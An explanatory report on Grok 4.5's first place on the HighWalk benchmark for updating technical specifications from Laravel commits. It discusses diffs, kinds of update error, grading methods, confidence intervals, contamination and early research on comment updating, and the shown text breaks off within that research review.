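# Grok 4.5 and the HighWalk benchmark for updating technical documentation

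## Grok 4.5 and the task of keeping specifications current

A July 2026 report ranked Grok 4.5, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, first on the HighWalk Benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a model can update technical specifications to match 46 commits (recorded code changes) from Laravel, a web application framework.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. HighWalk covers correcting documentation after somebody has changed the program, a dull and very common job in software.

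### Commits, diffs and specifications

Programmers usually keep a project's files in a version-control system, which stores the project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a set of changes to the files, with the programmer's message describing them. Some messages are nearly useless, so anyone who needs to know exactly what changed looks at the diff, the list of lines that the commit adds and removes. Diff tools print a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one, often with a few unchanged lines around them for context.

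A technical specification, or spec, states what a piece of software does and how its parts behave. It covers details that people rely on without reading the code, such as option names, default values, units, and what happens after a failure. Most lines of a program have no counterpart in the spec, so updating it from a diff takes more than line-by-line translation. Somebody has to work out whether and how the behaviour changed, then find every passage that describes that behaviour.

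Laravel is a widely used open-source framework for the programming language PHP. It supplies ready-made code for tasks that most web applications share, such as reading a database or running slow work in the background. Its makers now also offer a framework for Rust, but *Laravel Rust* (Rose, 2026) still described that one as new in December, so a benchmark from July almost certainly concerns the PHP framework.

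The PHP framework Laravel changes quickly. *Slow Job Alerts and Replica Commit IDs in Laravel 13.40* (Redmond, 2026) appeared on the site Laravel News on 4 November 2026. By 2 December, four weeks and five versions later, Redmond had covered version 13.45 in *Migration Durations and Job Memory Usage in Laravel 13.45* (2026).

One change in 13.45 illustrates the detail a spec has to record. A migration is a script that alters the structure of a database. When one finishes, Laravel sends a notice called `MigrationEnded` that other code can react to. The notice now includes a `duration`, which Redmond explains is the running time in milliseconds. His sample code logs a warning when the value passes 60,000, or one minute. A developer who read "seconds" in the spec and set the threshold at 60 would get a warning for every migration that took longer than 60 milliseconds.

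The same release also makes Laravel write to its database cache in batches. This may well change nothing that a user of the cache can observe, in which case a spec of the cache's behaviour needs no edit. Both releases came after the HighWalk result and cannot have been in the test as it stood in July, but they illustrate how the task involves deciding both whether to edit and what to write.

### Why documentation falls behind

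Documentation becomes outdated when the code changes and the text does not. This happens largely because of how teams divide the work. Programmers often submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before merging it into the main code. The programmer's job ends with the merge, but the document still has to be updated. According to Falconer's *How to use AI to keep documentation in sync with code*, that update is a separate task that falls to "whoever has the least time".

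Falconer sells software for this problem and so has reason to exaggerate it, but the complaint is not limited to vendors. *Supporting Automated Documentation Updates*, a research paper on projects with frequent releases, describes technical documentation as an often overlooked part of development. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, lists similar symptoms in *Meet the Workflows* (2026), including terms that drift and code examples that go out of date.

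There is also a more mechanical reason. People often notice a wrong line of code because it makes a test fail or a program crash. A wrong line in a spec does neither, so it can remain for years until a reader relies on it.

That reader may now be an AI system. Laravel's Boost toolkit gives coding agents documentation for the exact software versions a project uses. When Laravel announced it, the company warned that models without such context "invent APIs", meaning they call functions that do not exist. Boost includes more than 17,000 documentation entries. If those entries are out of date, the agent's code is likely to be too.

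### An invented example

Suppose that a web application can export a customer's records to a file. The application, the spec and the commits that follow are all invented. The spec contains this passage:

> An export stops if it has not finished within 60 seconds. The `timeout` option changes this limit. After a failed export, the application waits 60 seconds and tries once more.

A programmer decides that 60 seconds is too short, and also that `timeout` is a poor name. The commit has this diff:

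```diff
- $limit = $options['timeout'] ?? 60;
+ $limit = $options['max_seconds'] ?? 90;
  $retryDelay = 60;
```

The two question marks are PHP's way of setting a default: the program uses the option if the user has set it, and otherwise the number on the right. So the default limit has gone from 60 to 90 seconds, and the option has a new name. The third line has no sign in front of it and is unchanged. The correct spec is:

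> An export stops if it has not finished within 90 seconds. The `max_seconds` option changes this limit. After a failed export, the application waits 60 seconds and tries once more.

A considerate writer might add that `timeout` no longer works, which the diff also supports. Beyond that there is nothing to do.

An update can go wrong in at least four ways. A second commit illustrates the fourth. In it, the programmer only renames the internal variable `$limit` to `$maxRuntime`.

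| Error | Faulty text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed change | "An export stops if it has not finished within 90 seconds. The `timeout` option changes this limit." | The new default is there, but the option still has its old name. |
| Invented change | "An export stops if it has not finished within 90 seconds and sends the user an email." | Nothing in the diff concerns email. |
| Damage to a correct passage | "After a failed export, the application waits 90 seconds and tries once more." | The wait is still 60 seconds. |
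| Edit for a commit that needed none | "The application keeps the limit in `$maxRuntime`." | The second commit changed no behaviour, and users never see this name. |

All four faulty texts are fluent, and a reader without the diff would have no reason to doubt them, but some do much more harm than others. The needless edit mostly adds clutter, while the missed change is worse than it looks. A user who follows the old text and sets `timeout` to 300 will get a limit of 90 seconds and no error message, because the new code doesn't read an option of that name.

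A careless search-and-replace would produce the damaged passage, since the number 60 occurs twice in the original with different meanings. Real renames can lead to the same mistake. On the day Grok 4.5 came out, xAI replaced references to two older models with references to the new one throughout its developer documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (July 2025)* (2026), a log of changes to those pages. One of the old names was `grok-build-0.1`. That name still appears under 19 May in the company's dated list of releases, and replacing it there would have introduced an error, because that is the model the company released that day.

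A model can easily avoid some of these errors by making others. If it never edited anything, it would add no false information and damage no correct text, but it would miss every change. Rewriting whole pages for each commit would probably catch the new default and the new option name, but the model would be much more likely to introduce errors into correct sentences.

Some working tools deal with this by splitting the job. In Code-to-Docs, which Red Hat (2026) describes for its developers, one command reads a diff and lists the documents that seem to need an update, with a reason for each. A person can then remove documents from the list before a second command drafts the new text. This review catches needless edits before the tool makes them, but it does much less to prevent an invented email, which arises only during drafting.

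### Grok 4.5 and its maker

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), presents the model as suited to coding, office work and "agentic tasks", in which a model works through many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Axios' *Scoop*, a news report on the launch, also describes it as more a tool for coding and agent work than a consumer chatbot.

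Vals AI's *Grok 4.5* (2026), a results page from a firm that tests models, gives the release date as 16 July, which matches no release by SpaceXAI, the model's maker. SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* list the launch on 8 July and the opening to developers in the European Union on 17 July, with nothing in between. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot added the model only on 28 July. The update log on Vals AI's page shows that the firm evaluated Grok 4.5 on 8 July, so 16 July is most likely a mistake.

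The maker's name causes more confusion, because sources call the company both xAI and SpaceXAI. Musk founded xAI in 2023, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. It changed its name to SpaceXAI on 6 July, two days before the launch of Grok 4.5, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Many writers kept using the old name. Falconer (2026), in a comparison of Grok 4.5 with three rival models from the same month, uses "xAI" throughout its description of the model. According to a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the maker's technical summary, SpaceXAI is a trade name of XAI LLC and the two names are interchangeable.

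SpaceXAI built the model with Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for writing code. Axios reported that SpaceXAI had already acquired Cursor, but Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, called it a "soon-to-be subsidiary", which suggests the companies had agreed to a deal but not completed it.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from Cursor's own product, showing how developers and AI agents work with existing code. SpaceXAI's model card describes this only as "supplemental training" on anonymised Cursor data. The card also gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

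The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. SpaceXAI says it used hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step software engineering, with both automatic checks and other models as graders. Cursor adds that many of the problems had to be too hard for the best existing models to solve, since a model learns nothing new from tasks it can already do.

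Neither company mentions training the model to update documentation, but a model trained on that much of developers' daily work has had a lot of practice reading code changes, which is the first step in the task. Whether it also learned to leave correct sentences alone is harder to guess from the training, because a grader that only runs the code would not detect unnecessary edits to the documentation.

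Grok 4.5 has a context window of 500,000 tokens, which is the most it can take in at once. *Grok 4.5*, from the model-measurement firm Artificial Analysis, equates this to about 750 A4 pages. A long specification and a large diff would fit together with room to spare, so the model need not work from fragments. Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, to low, medium or high, with high as the default.

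At launch, Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Musk compared it with, cost $5 and $25, according to Axios, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6. The software engineer Osmani points out in *Notes on Grok 4.5* that Grok 4.5's rates double to $4 and $12 once the context passes 200,000 tokens, which easily happens in work on a large codebase. Cursor also sells a faster variant at $4 and $18.

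Updating a spec costs little at these prices. If the spec, the diff and the surrounding code came to 100,000 tokens and Grok 4.5 wrote 5,000, the job would cost 23 cents at the standard rate. With Opus 4.8, the same number of tokens would cost about 63 cents. At either price, paying a programmer to check the result for a few minutes would cost more than the update.

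## What is known of the HighWalk Benchmark and its result

Almost nothing about HighWalk is public except Grok 4.5's first place and a brief description of the task. Web and news searches found no site, paper or article about the benchmark, but they did not cover posts on X or code repositories, where its makers may have described it. The makers' identity, their method, the competing models and all the scores remain unknown.

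SpaceXAI's model card reports results from many coding tests, including some in which Grok 4.5 came first, but not from HighWalk. The omission shows little, because the company revised the card on 20 July and the HighWalk result may have come out after that. SpaceXAI may also have been unaware of the test or thought it not worth listing.

### Which commits, and in what order

"Laravel commits" could mean changes to the Laravel framework itself or to an application built with it. The difference matters mainly because of contamination, the presence of a test's material or answers in a model's training data. The framework's code and documentation are public, and Grok 4.5's pretraining data runs to January 2026. If the commits are older than that, the model may have been trained on both the code changes and the documentation that people wrote afterwards, and could have recalled some of the answers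 instead of working them out. This would be much less likely with a company's private application. Contamination could also have helped Grok's rivals, so it would not necessarily explain why Grok came first.

It is also unclear how the test used the 46 commits. They may have been separate tasks, each with its own copy of the spec, so a mistake on one would not affect the others. They may have formed a sequence, with the model revising one document throughout, so an early error could survive to the end. Or the model may have received all 46 at once and made one large update.

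The right answer can depend on whether the model received the commits one at a time or all at once. Suppose that in the invented export feature, the tenth commit raises the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds and the thirtieth puts it back to 60. A model that works through the commits in sequence should edit the spec twice, while one that gets them all at once should leave the limit alone because the spec is already correct. A single batch would also yield one updated document per run instead of 46 separate results, which is much less to base a ranking on.

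### What the models had to work with

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it files, tools and instructions. SpaceXAI's card includes an example from DeepSWE, a test of solving problems in real codebases. In version 1.0, each model ran in its own provider's harness, and Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 62% to 55.8%. In version 1.1, which used a single harness called mini-swe-agent, Opus won by 59% to 53%. The benchmark itself also changed between versions, so the harness may explain only part of the reversal. Still, either result alone would make the order of the two models look more settled than it was.

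The most useful thing to know about HighWalk's harness would be how much of the search for outdated passages it left to the model. If it provided a diff and the exact passage to correct, the benchmark tested only the writing. If it provided a long spec and the whole codebase, the model also had to find every affected passage, which is often harder than the writing.

Reasoning effort raises a similar problem. In SpaceXAI's comparisons, Grok 4.5 ran at "high", its default and top setting, while most rivals ran at settings called "max" or "xhigh". If HighWalk ran every model at its default, Grok would have run at full effort, and any rival with a default below its maximum would have been at a disadvantage.

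Other benchmarks built around web frameworks publish this kind of detail. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a benchmark for Ruby on Rails, gives the effort levels in its methodology. Full records of its first two rounds are also online, with "every command, diff, and verdict". Similar records for HighWalk would let readers check whether a model had missed a change or damaged a correct sentence, and whether the grader had detected the error.

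The number of runs matters too, because a model can do well on one attempt and worse on the next. Laravel tested six models on writing code and found noticeable variation when it reran some of the evaluations. If HighWalk's makers ran each model only once, a second run could easily have reversed a narrow win.

### First among which models, and by how much

First place on HighWalk means little without a list of the other models tested, and no public source shows whether they included Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test in SpaceXAI's card, Grok 4.5 came third with 64.7%, behind Fable 5 with 80.4% and Opus 4.8 with 69.2%. Without those two models, Grok would have come first, 0.4 points ahead of the older Opus 4.7.

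The margin is just as important. If HighWalk counted each commit as a pass or a fail, one commit would be worth about 2.2 percentage points, and a single commit could have separated first place from second. Close finishes are common once a test is too easy for the best models. Laravel reports that leading models, with help from its Boost toolkit, now score at or near 100% on its own 17 coding tasks. A ranking of models that all score that high would be little help in choosing between them. But if Grok had updated the spec correctly for 40 commits and the runner-up for 25, the result would be hard to dismiss even without knowing much about the harness.

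Scores would also show whether the winner performed well. A model could come first with 20 correct updates out of 46 if every other model did worse, but a team using it would still have to check every update. The cost per update would also help the team, particularly if a cheaper model came a close second.

Who ran the test also matters. A company that sells documentation software built on Grok would have an interest in the result, as would SpaceXAI or its partner Cursor. That would not make the result false, but it would make the full records more important, since outsiders would need a way to check the grading.

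It is also unknown whether HighWalk's makers have tested any models since July. By 17 August, Kryukov and Petrov were already publishing results for Grok 4.6, so Grok 4.5's first place may not have lasted long.

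## How updates are graded and what 46 commits can show

A spec can't be tested by running it, as a program can, so a documentation benchmark needs another way to decide whether an update is correct. HighWalk's method is unknown. It most likely compared each update with a human-written text, checked it against a list of required facts, had another model judge it, or had someone work from the updated document. It may also have combined several of these methods.

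### Grading an update

Comparison with a human-written text is the cheapest method, because a public project such as Laravel often has the text already. Software can count the words that the two versions share. The trouble is that one or two words may carry the whole update. In the invented export example, the correct passage has 30 words. The damaged version, in which the application waits 90 seconds after a failure instead of 60, differs in one of them and scores 97%. The old passage differs in two, so a model that did nothing at all would score 93%. This update would do much worse:

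> Exports can run for at most 90 seconds unless the user sets `max_seconds`. If an export fails, the application retries it once after 60 seconds.

A rule that required an exact match would catch all four kinds of error, but it would also reject this passage, which is correct. A person who compared the two texts by meaning would do better than either rule, provided the human-written text was correct.

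A checklist avoids the problem of wording. For the export commit, it might require a limit of 90 seconds, an option called `max_seconds` and a wait of 60 seconds after a failure. The wait belongs on the list even though the commit didn't change it, because a list of only new facts would catch missed changes but not damage to facts that should have stayed the same. Invented facts are harder to catch because nobody can list in advance everything a model might make up. If a commit changes no behaviour, though, software only has to check that the new spec is identical to the old one.

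Good checklists take a lot of work to write. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that combines software tests with rubrics (lists of requirements for a grader) and other checks. One criterion is "scope discipline", which presumably means changing no more than the task needs. More than 20 open-source developers built the benchmark, spending over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 46 commits would take about 1,840 hours, or roughly a working year, although a checklist for a short spec should take far less time.

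The grading method closest to a spec's purpose is a practical test, in which a person or model that has not seen the code answers questions from the updated document or builds something with it. A developer working from the half-updated export passage would soon find that `timeout` no longer worked. Needless edits would usually go undetected, because clutter rarely stops anyone from building something.

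The reader may also know the answers without the document. *Validator Bench* gives models programming tasks based on file formats such as YAML 1.2, both with and without the format's specification. Its developer, okuvshynov, expects the models to know YAML already, so the comparison helps separate what the document contributed from what the model remembered. A practical test of Laravel documentation would need a similar comparison.

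If the reader has to build a program, the test machine can also affect the result. Anthropic ran the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The model succeeded more often when the limits were looser.

| Method | Missed change | Invented change | Damage to a correct passage | Needless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
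| Shared words with a human-written text | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Checklist | Good | Poor | Good if the list includes unchanged facts | Good if software also compares the old and new specs |
| Model judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
| Practical test | Good if a task uses the changed behaviour | Only if a task involves the invention | Good if a task uses that passage | Poor |

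Benchmark designers also have to decide how much credit an update should lose for one error. An update with the right default but the wrong option name could earn half a point or none. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a test of how well AI-written code holds up as a project grows, reports three solve rates of differing strictness. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 16.33% to 14.29% on the strictest, but Sol leads by 70.92% to 69.39% on the most lenient. Neither gap is large, but which model ranks first depends on the solve rate used.

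### Model judges

A model judge reads the diff, the old spec and the new spec, and decides whether the update is right. It can in principle catch all four errors, including inventions that no checklist covers, and it costs very little.

Much of the research on model judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This is good evidence that a model can replace a person in judging which of two answers is nicer to read, but weaker evidence that it will notice when a number has changed from 60 to 90.

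Judges did much worse at identifying correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) includes a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had to write its own answer before comparing two responses. It scored 56.57% overall, where guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4o is now a very old model and a current one would do far better, but the result shows that the 80% agreement on preferences did not mean judges could reliably tell which answer was correct.

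A stronger judge may still be biased. Model judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so careful testers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Model judges also tend to score longer answers higher, which is a problem when grading documentation. An update that explains the internal variable `$maxRuntime` is longer than one that correctly leaves the spec unchanged, and may look more thorough.

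Many judges also prefer text that resembles their own. If HighWalk used a single judge from one of the competing companies, that company's models may have had an advantage. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of different models instead, so that no one model's preferences decide the result. A panel helps less with biases that all its members share, such as a preference for longer text. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a judge meant to be less biased and more consistent, and cites surveys that list robustness as an open challenge.

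Narrower questions should make grading depend less on the judge's taste. The question "Does this text give the default limit as 90 seconds?" leaves almost no room for taste, unlike "Which update is better?" A judge answering such narrow questions is filling in a checklist, and a person can check a sample of its answers in a few minutes.

That check is worth making because grading mistakes can be larger than the differences between models. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), a July 2026 round of one developer's coding tests, re-audited earlier results and lowered GPT-5.5 from 96 points to 85 and GPT-5.4 from 97 to 95. The gap between the two models grew from one point to ten. In a test of 46 commits, an 11-point correction would mean that the grader had misgraded five commits for one model.

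### How precise one score is

Even with perfect grading, luck could affect a model's score. HighWalk's real scores are unknown, so this example is hypothetical. If the 46 commits were separate pass-or-fail tasks and a model passed 37, it would score about 80%.

Another 46 commits of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval gives a range for the underlying pass rate, which is the share of such commits the model would pass if it tried an unlimited number of them. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the underlying rate 95% of the time.

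The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests. If *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, it is:

```text
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For 37 passes out of 46, the interval is centred on 78.1% with a half-width of 11.3 points, so it runs from about 67% to 89%. A model that scores 80% on such a test may therefore have a true failure rate anywhere from about one commit in nine to one in three.

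The simpler formula that most people learn first is *p* plus or minus *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Here it gives 69% to 92%, which is not very different from the Wilson interval, but it works badly for pass rates near 100%. If a model passed all 46 commits, the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval would run from 92% to 100%. For a perfect score on the 17 coding tasks that Laravel uses, the Wilson interval would start at 82%.

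Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known pass rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and results were worse for smaller tests. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible pass rates and narrow it as results come in. For 37 passes out of 46, a Bayesian interval that starts with every pass rate equally likely is practically the same as Wilson's.

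In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the central limit theorem for routine use, but assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree mainly about medium-sized tests. HighWalk's 46 commits are a small sample by either paper's standard.

Some companies already publish this kind of margin. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* gives Grok 4.5's score on a software engineering test as 51.2%, plus or minus 6.0 points. A leaderboard without margins would not show that 12-point range.

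### Whether the leader is really better

When two models have done the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Checking whether the intervals around their scores overlap wastes information, because commits that are easy for one model are mostly easy for the other, and those that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing by question cuts the variance of the estimated gap by a third without any further testing.

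For passes and fails, the simplest such comparison is the sign test, which uses only the commits on which exactly one of the two models succeeded. If the models were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on any of those commits. The p-value is the probability that equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

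Here are some invented results for two models on 46 commits:

| Commits that only the leader passed | Commits that only the runner-up passed | Lead in percentage points | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 3 | 8.7 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 2 | 13.0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 13.0 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 17.4 | 0.02 |

Two equally good models would produce a 7–3 split or a more uneven one about a third of the time, even though 7–3 gives a lead of almost nine points. The two middle rows have the same lead but quite different p-values, so the final scores alone are not enough to run this test. A lead must be at least six commits to reach significance, and a six-commit lead does so only if the runner-up wins none.

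A p-value of 0.34 does not mean that the models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can give the probability that one model is better than another. For the 7–3 split, a simple Bayesian calculation that starts with every win rate equally likely gives a probability of 89%. A team choosing between these two models at the same price, with no other information, should choose the leader, though the order could plausibly reverse next time.

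Vals AI's *Vals-Smith* reports results from a real test of about this size, also on a single open-source project. The test has 58 tasks from Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 49, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 48 each, and Grok 4.5 had 47.

According to the page, Sol and Fable 5 together solved 54 different tasks, which means that both solved 43, Sol alone solved six and Fable 5 alone solved five. A 6–5 split is as even as 11 tasks allow, so the test gives no evidence that Sol is better than Fable 5. Sol's two-task lead over Grok 4.5 can't be statistically significant either, because the p-value would be 0.5 even if Sol had solved every task Grok did plus two more. Many buyers will find it more useful to compare costs, which were $0.71 per test for Grok and $2.46 for Sol.

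### When the commits are not separate tasks

These calculations assume that success on one commit doesn't affect success on the next. That assumption is wrong if the model revised a single document, one commit after another. If it got the name of an option wrong at the fifth commit and eight later commits involved the same passage, a strict grader would fail all nine, and one mistake would lower the score by 20 points instead of 2.2.

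SlopCode Bench has 196 checkpoints, but they belong to only 36 problems, and a model's early choices on a problem affect its later work on it. This makes 36 the safer sample size for judging how much luck affected the results. Likewise, one chain of 46 commits is closer to one independent result than to 46.

If the model received all the commits in one batch, a grader could still check the resulting document for 46 facts. But the model would have written them all in the same attempt, so a single bad decision, such as rewriting the whole spec from scratch, could affect most of them. The Wilson interval and the sign test would then make the result look far more certain than it was.

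Separate tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this with grade-school mathematics problems built from templates, each with many variants that differ in their details. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed as narrow as before and contained the true score 51% of the time.

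Commits from one project are unlikely to be that similar, but if a dozen of HighWalk's 46 only renamed options, the benchmark contained fewer than 46 independent tests.

Statisticians usually correct for such groups with clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation between scores on questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. The method compares groups with each other, so it needs many of them and can't be used on a single document, which is only one group. Bowyer and colleagues found that this method, too, gave unreliable intervals on small tests.

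### Single runs and lucky winners

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Miller's planning formula includes the luck that this brings into a single run. It gives the smallest true gap between two models that a test will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

```text
gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √( (D + L₁/K + L₂/K) / n )
```

*D* measures how much the gap between the models varies from task to task. *L₁* and *L₂* measure how much chance affects each model's result on a single run, *K* is the number of runs, and *n* is the number of tasks. Miller's values of 1/9 for *D* and 1/6 for each *L* are illustrative and don't come from a real benchmark, but he considers 1/9 reasonable for planning.

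With 46 tasks and one run per model, the smallest detectable gap under the formula is 28 points. Ten runs per model would reduce it to 16, and infinitely many would reduce it only to 14, because the 46 tasks are a sample of all possible tasks. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, even with no random variation between runs. A benchmark as small as HighWalk can therefore detect large differences between models, but not the small ones that usually separate the top few.

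Makers of other small benchmarks do run models repeatedly. FrontierSWE has only 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* reports five runs per task. The Ruby on Rails benchmark reports 63 runs per model. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had each completed 58, and Claude Fable 5 had completed 57. The report mentions three attempts at one task, so the 63 runs are probably 21 tasks tried three times each. Repeating tasks is sensible, but the 63 results aren't independent, and a lead of one run doesn't show that one model is better.

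Small changes to the setup add further noise. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI describes trying different prompts and randomness settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and even that spread was not statistically significant on a test of that size. HighWalk has 46 commits, less than a quarter of the number of questions in GPQA Diamond.

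Picking the top scorer from several models makes the problem worse. Suppose that ten models would each pass 80% of commits in the long run. If each takes a test of 46 commits once, and their results are independent, the top model will on average pass about 41, or 89%. On a second test, its expected score would be 80%, and it would be no more likely than the others to come first again. The sign test does not allow for this, because it assumes that someone chose the two models before seeing the scores.

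If ten equally capable models took 20 small benchmarks, each would come first on an average of two by chance, and its maker could truthfully advertise those wins.

### Answers in the training data

Running more tests reduces the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of contamination. Cursor has disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training. CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, takes its tasks from real Cursor sessions, and Cursor warns in the version 3.2 results that Grok 4.5 has an advantage of unclear size. Grok 4.5 scores 66.7% at high effort, level with Claude Opus 5 at the same setting, but this score is hard to interpret without knowing how large the advantage is. Cursor has removed the data for future models.

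SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from 12 public Python projects, had a more general version of this problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly depended on how much of the test a model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

A test built on the public Laravel framework would be similarly exposed. This could sometimes lower a score, because a model that remembered the current documentation might add a feature that arrived three versions after the commit it was given. The statement would be true of Laravel today, but in the test it would count as an invented change.

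Benchmark makers have found several ways to avoid contamination. DeepSWE uses new tasks written for real projects instead of changes that somebody has already made. One task, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to add a new way of slicing lists and text to a small programming language. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code licensed from real businesses, so neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. The company tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, with eight runs for each combination and task, or 640 scored runs in all. This design deals well with contamination and with luck between runs, but ten tasks is a small sample.

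It would have been easier for HighWalk's makers to use 46 commits from after January 2026, when Grok 4.5's pretraining data ends. Laravel changes so often that they could have found that many by July. Using these commits would not have been a complete safeguard, because later stages of training can include newer material.

A tester can also check directly for memorised answers. If a real commit raised a limit from 60 to 90 seconds, the tester can change the 90 in the diff to 85. A model that still writes 90 has probably memorised the answer, or at least isn't reading the diff carefully.

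### One project

Even a clean test with many runs would only measure how well models update Laravel's documentation. Epoch AI has raised a similar concern about SWE-bench Verified, which mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects and may not predict performance on a company's private code. HighWalk would cover only one project, compared with 12 in SWE-bench Verified.

Qiu estimated how much this matters, using public results for 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified. He repeatedly drew 40 of its 500 tasks and compared each system's score on those 40 with its score on all 500. When he drew the 40 at random, ordinary 95% intervals contained the 500-task score 95% of the time. When all 40 came from one project, the intervals contained it 83% of the time.

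Qiu also tried the usual correction, resampling whole projects from the test's own results, but it never worked with a single project. The missing information has to come from outside the test, so he takes it from ten other AI systems' results on the same 500 tasks, which cover all 12 projects. A standard formula from survey research then gives the factor by which the variance grows: 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks per project and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a project are. His typical value for *ρ* was only 0.037, but with 46 commits from one project the factor is still about 2.7.

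On that basis, 46 Laravel commits would measure a model's general ability about as precisely as 17 commits from a random mix of projects. The interval around the hypothetical score of 80% would widen from 67–89% to about 57–93%. Qiu's figure comes from bug fixes in Python, so the right value for documentation in a PHP project could be higher or lower.

A ranking may be affected less than the scores. When Qiu allowed for task difficulty, *ρ* fell to 0.012. Much of the difference between projects therefore came from how hard their tasks were. If Laravel's documentation is easy to update, it is probably easy for every model, and all the scores will rise together. The order would change if one model was much better at PHP than its rivals, or unusually good with Laravel. That would be a good reason for a team that builds web applications with Laravel to choose it, but a team that documents medical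 devices or tax software would gain little.

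## What experiments and company practice show about updating documentation with AI

Keeping a document current requires deciding whether a code change affects the text and then editing the text correctly. Most researchers have tested only the editing, by giving a model a passage they already knew was outdated. Language models do fairly well at that, but much worse when they have to find the few code changes that affect a document among the many that don't.

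### Early work on comments and vanished names

The first studies dealt with comments, the short explanations that programmers write inside code. In *Learning to Update Natural Language Comments Based on Code Changes*, Panthaplackel, Nie and colleagues (2020) searched the histories of open-source projects for cases where a programmer had changed a method (a named block of code that does one job) and its comment together. They trained a model to produce a series of edits to the old comment instead of writing a new one. It did better than the methods they compared it with, both on automatic measures and in human readers' judgment, but the results also showed that the task was hard.

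In the same year, Liu and colleagues built CUP, a neural network that learned patterns of comment updates from old comments and the changed pieces of code. According to *HatCUP* (2022), a paper about a later system, CUP could fail when a lot of code changed at once or when the change wasn't directly connected to the old comment's wording.

*LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from a set of Android development tools. A method used to load a list of IDs from a file and return their names, but a programmer changed it to return only true or false. CUP left the comment unchanged, so it still described a list of names. The programmer deleted that phrase but didn't mention the new return value. GPT-4o, running inside the paper's own system, produced the best of the three comments by writing that the method "returns true if successful".

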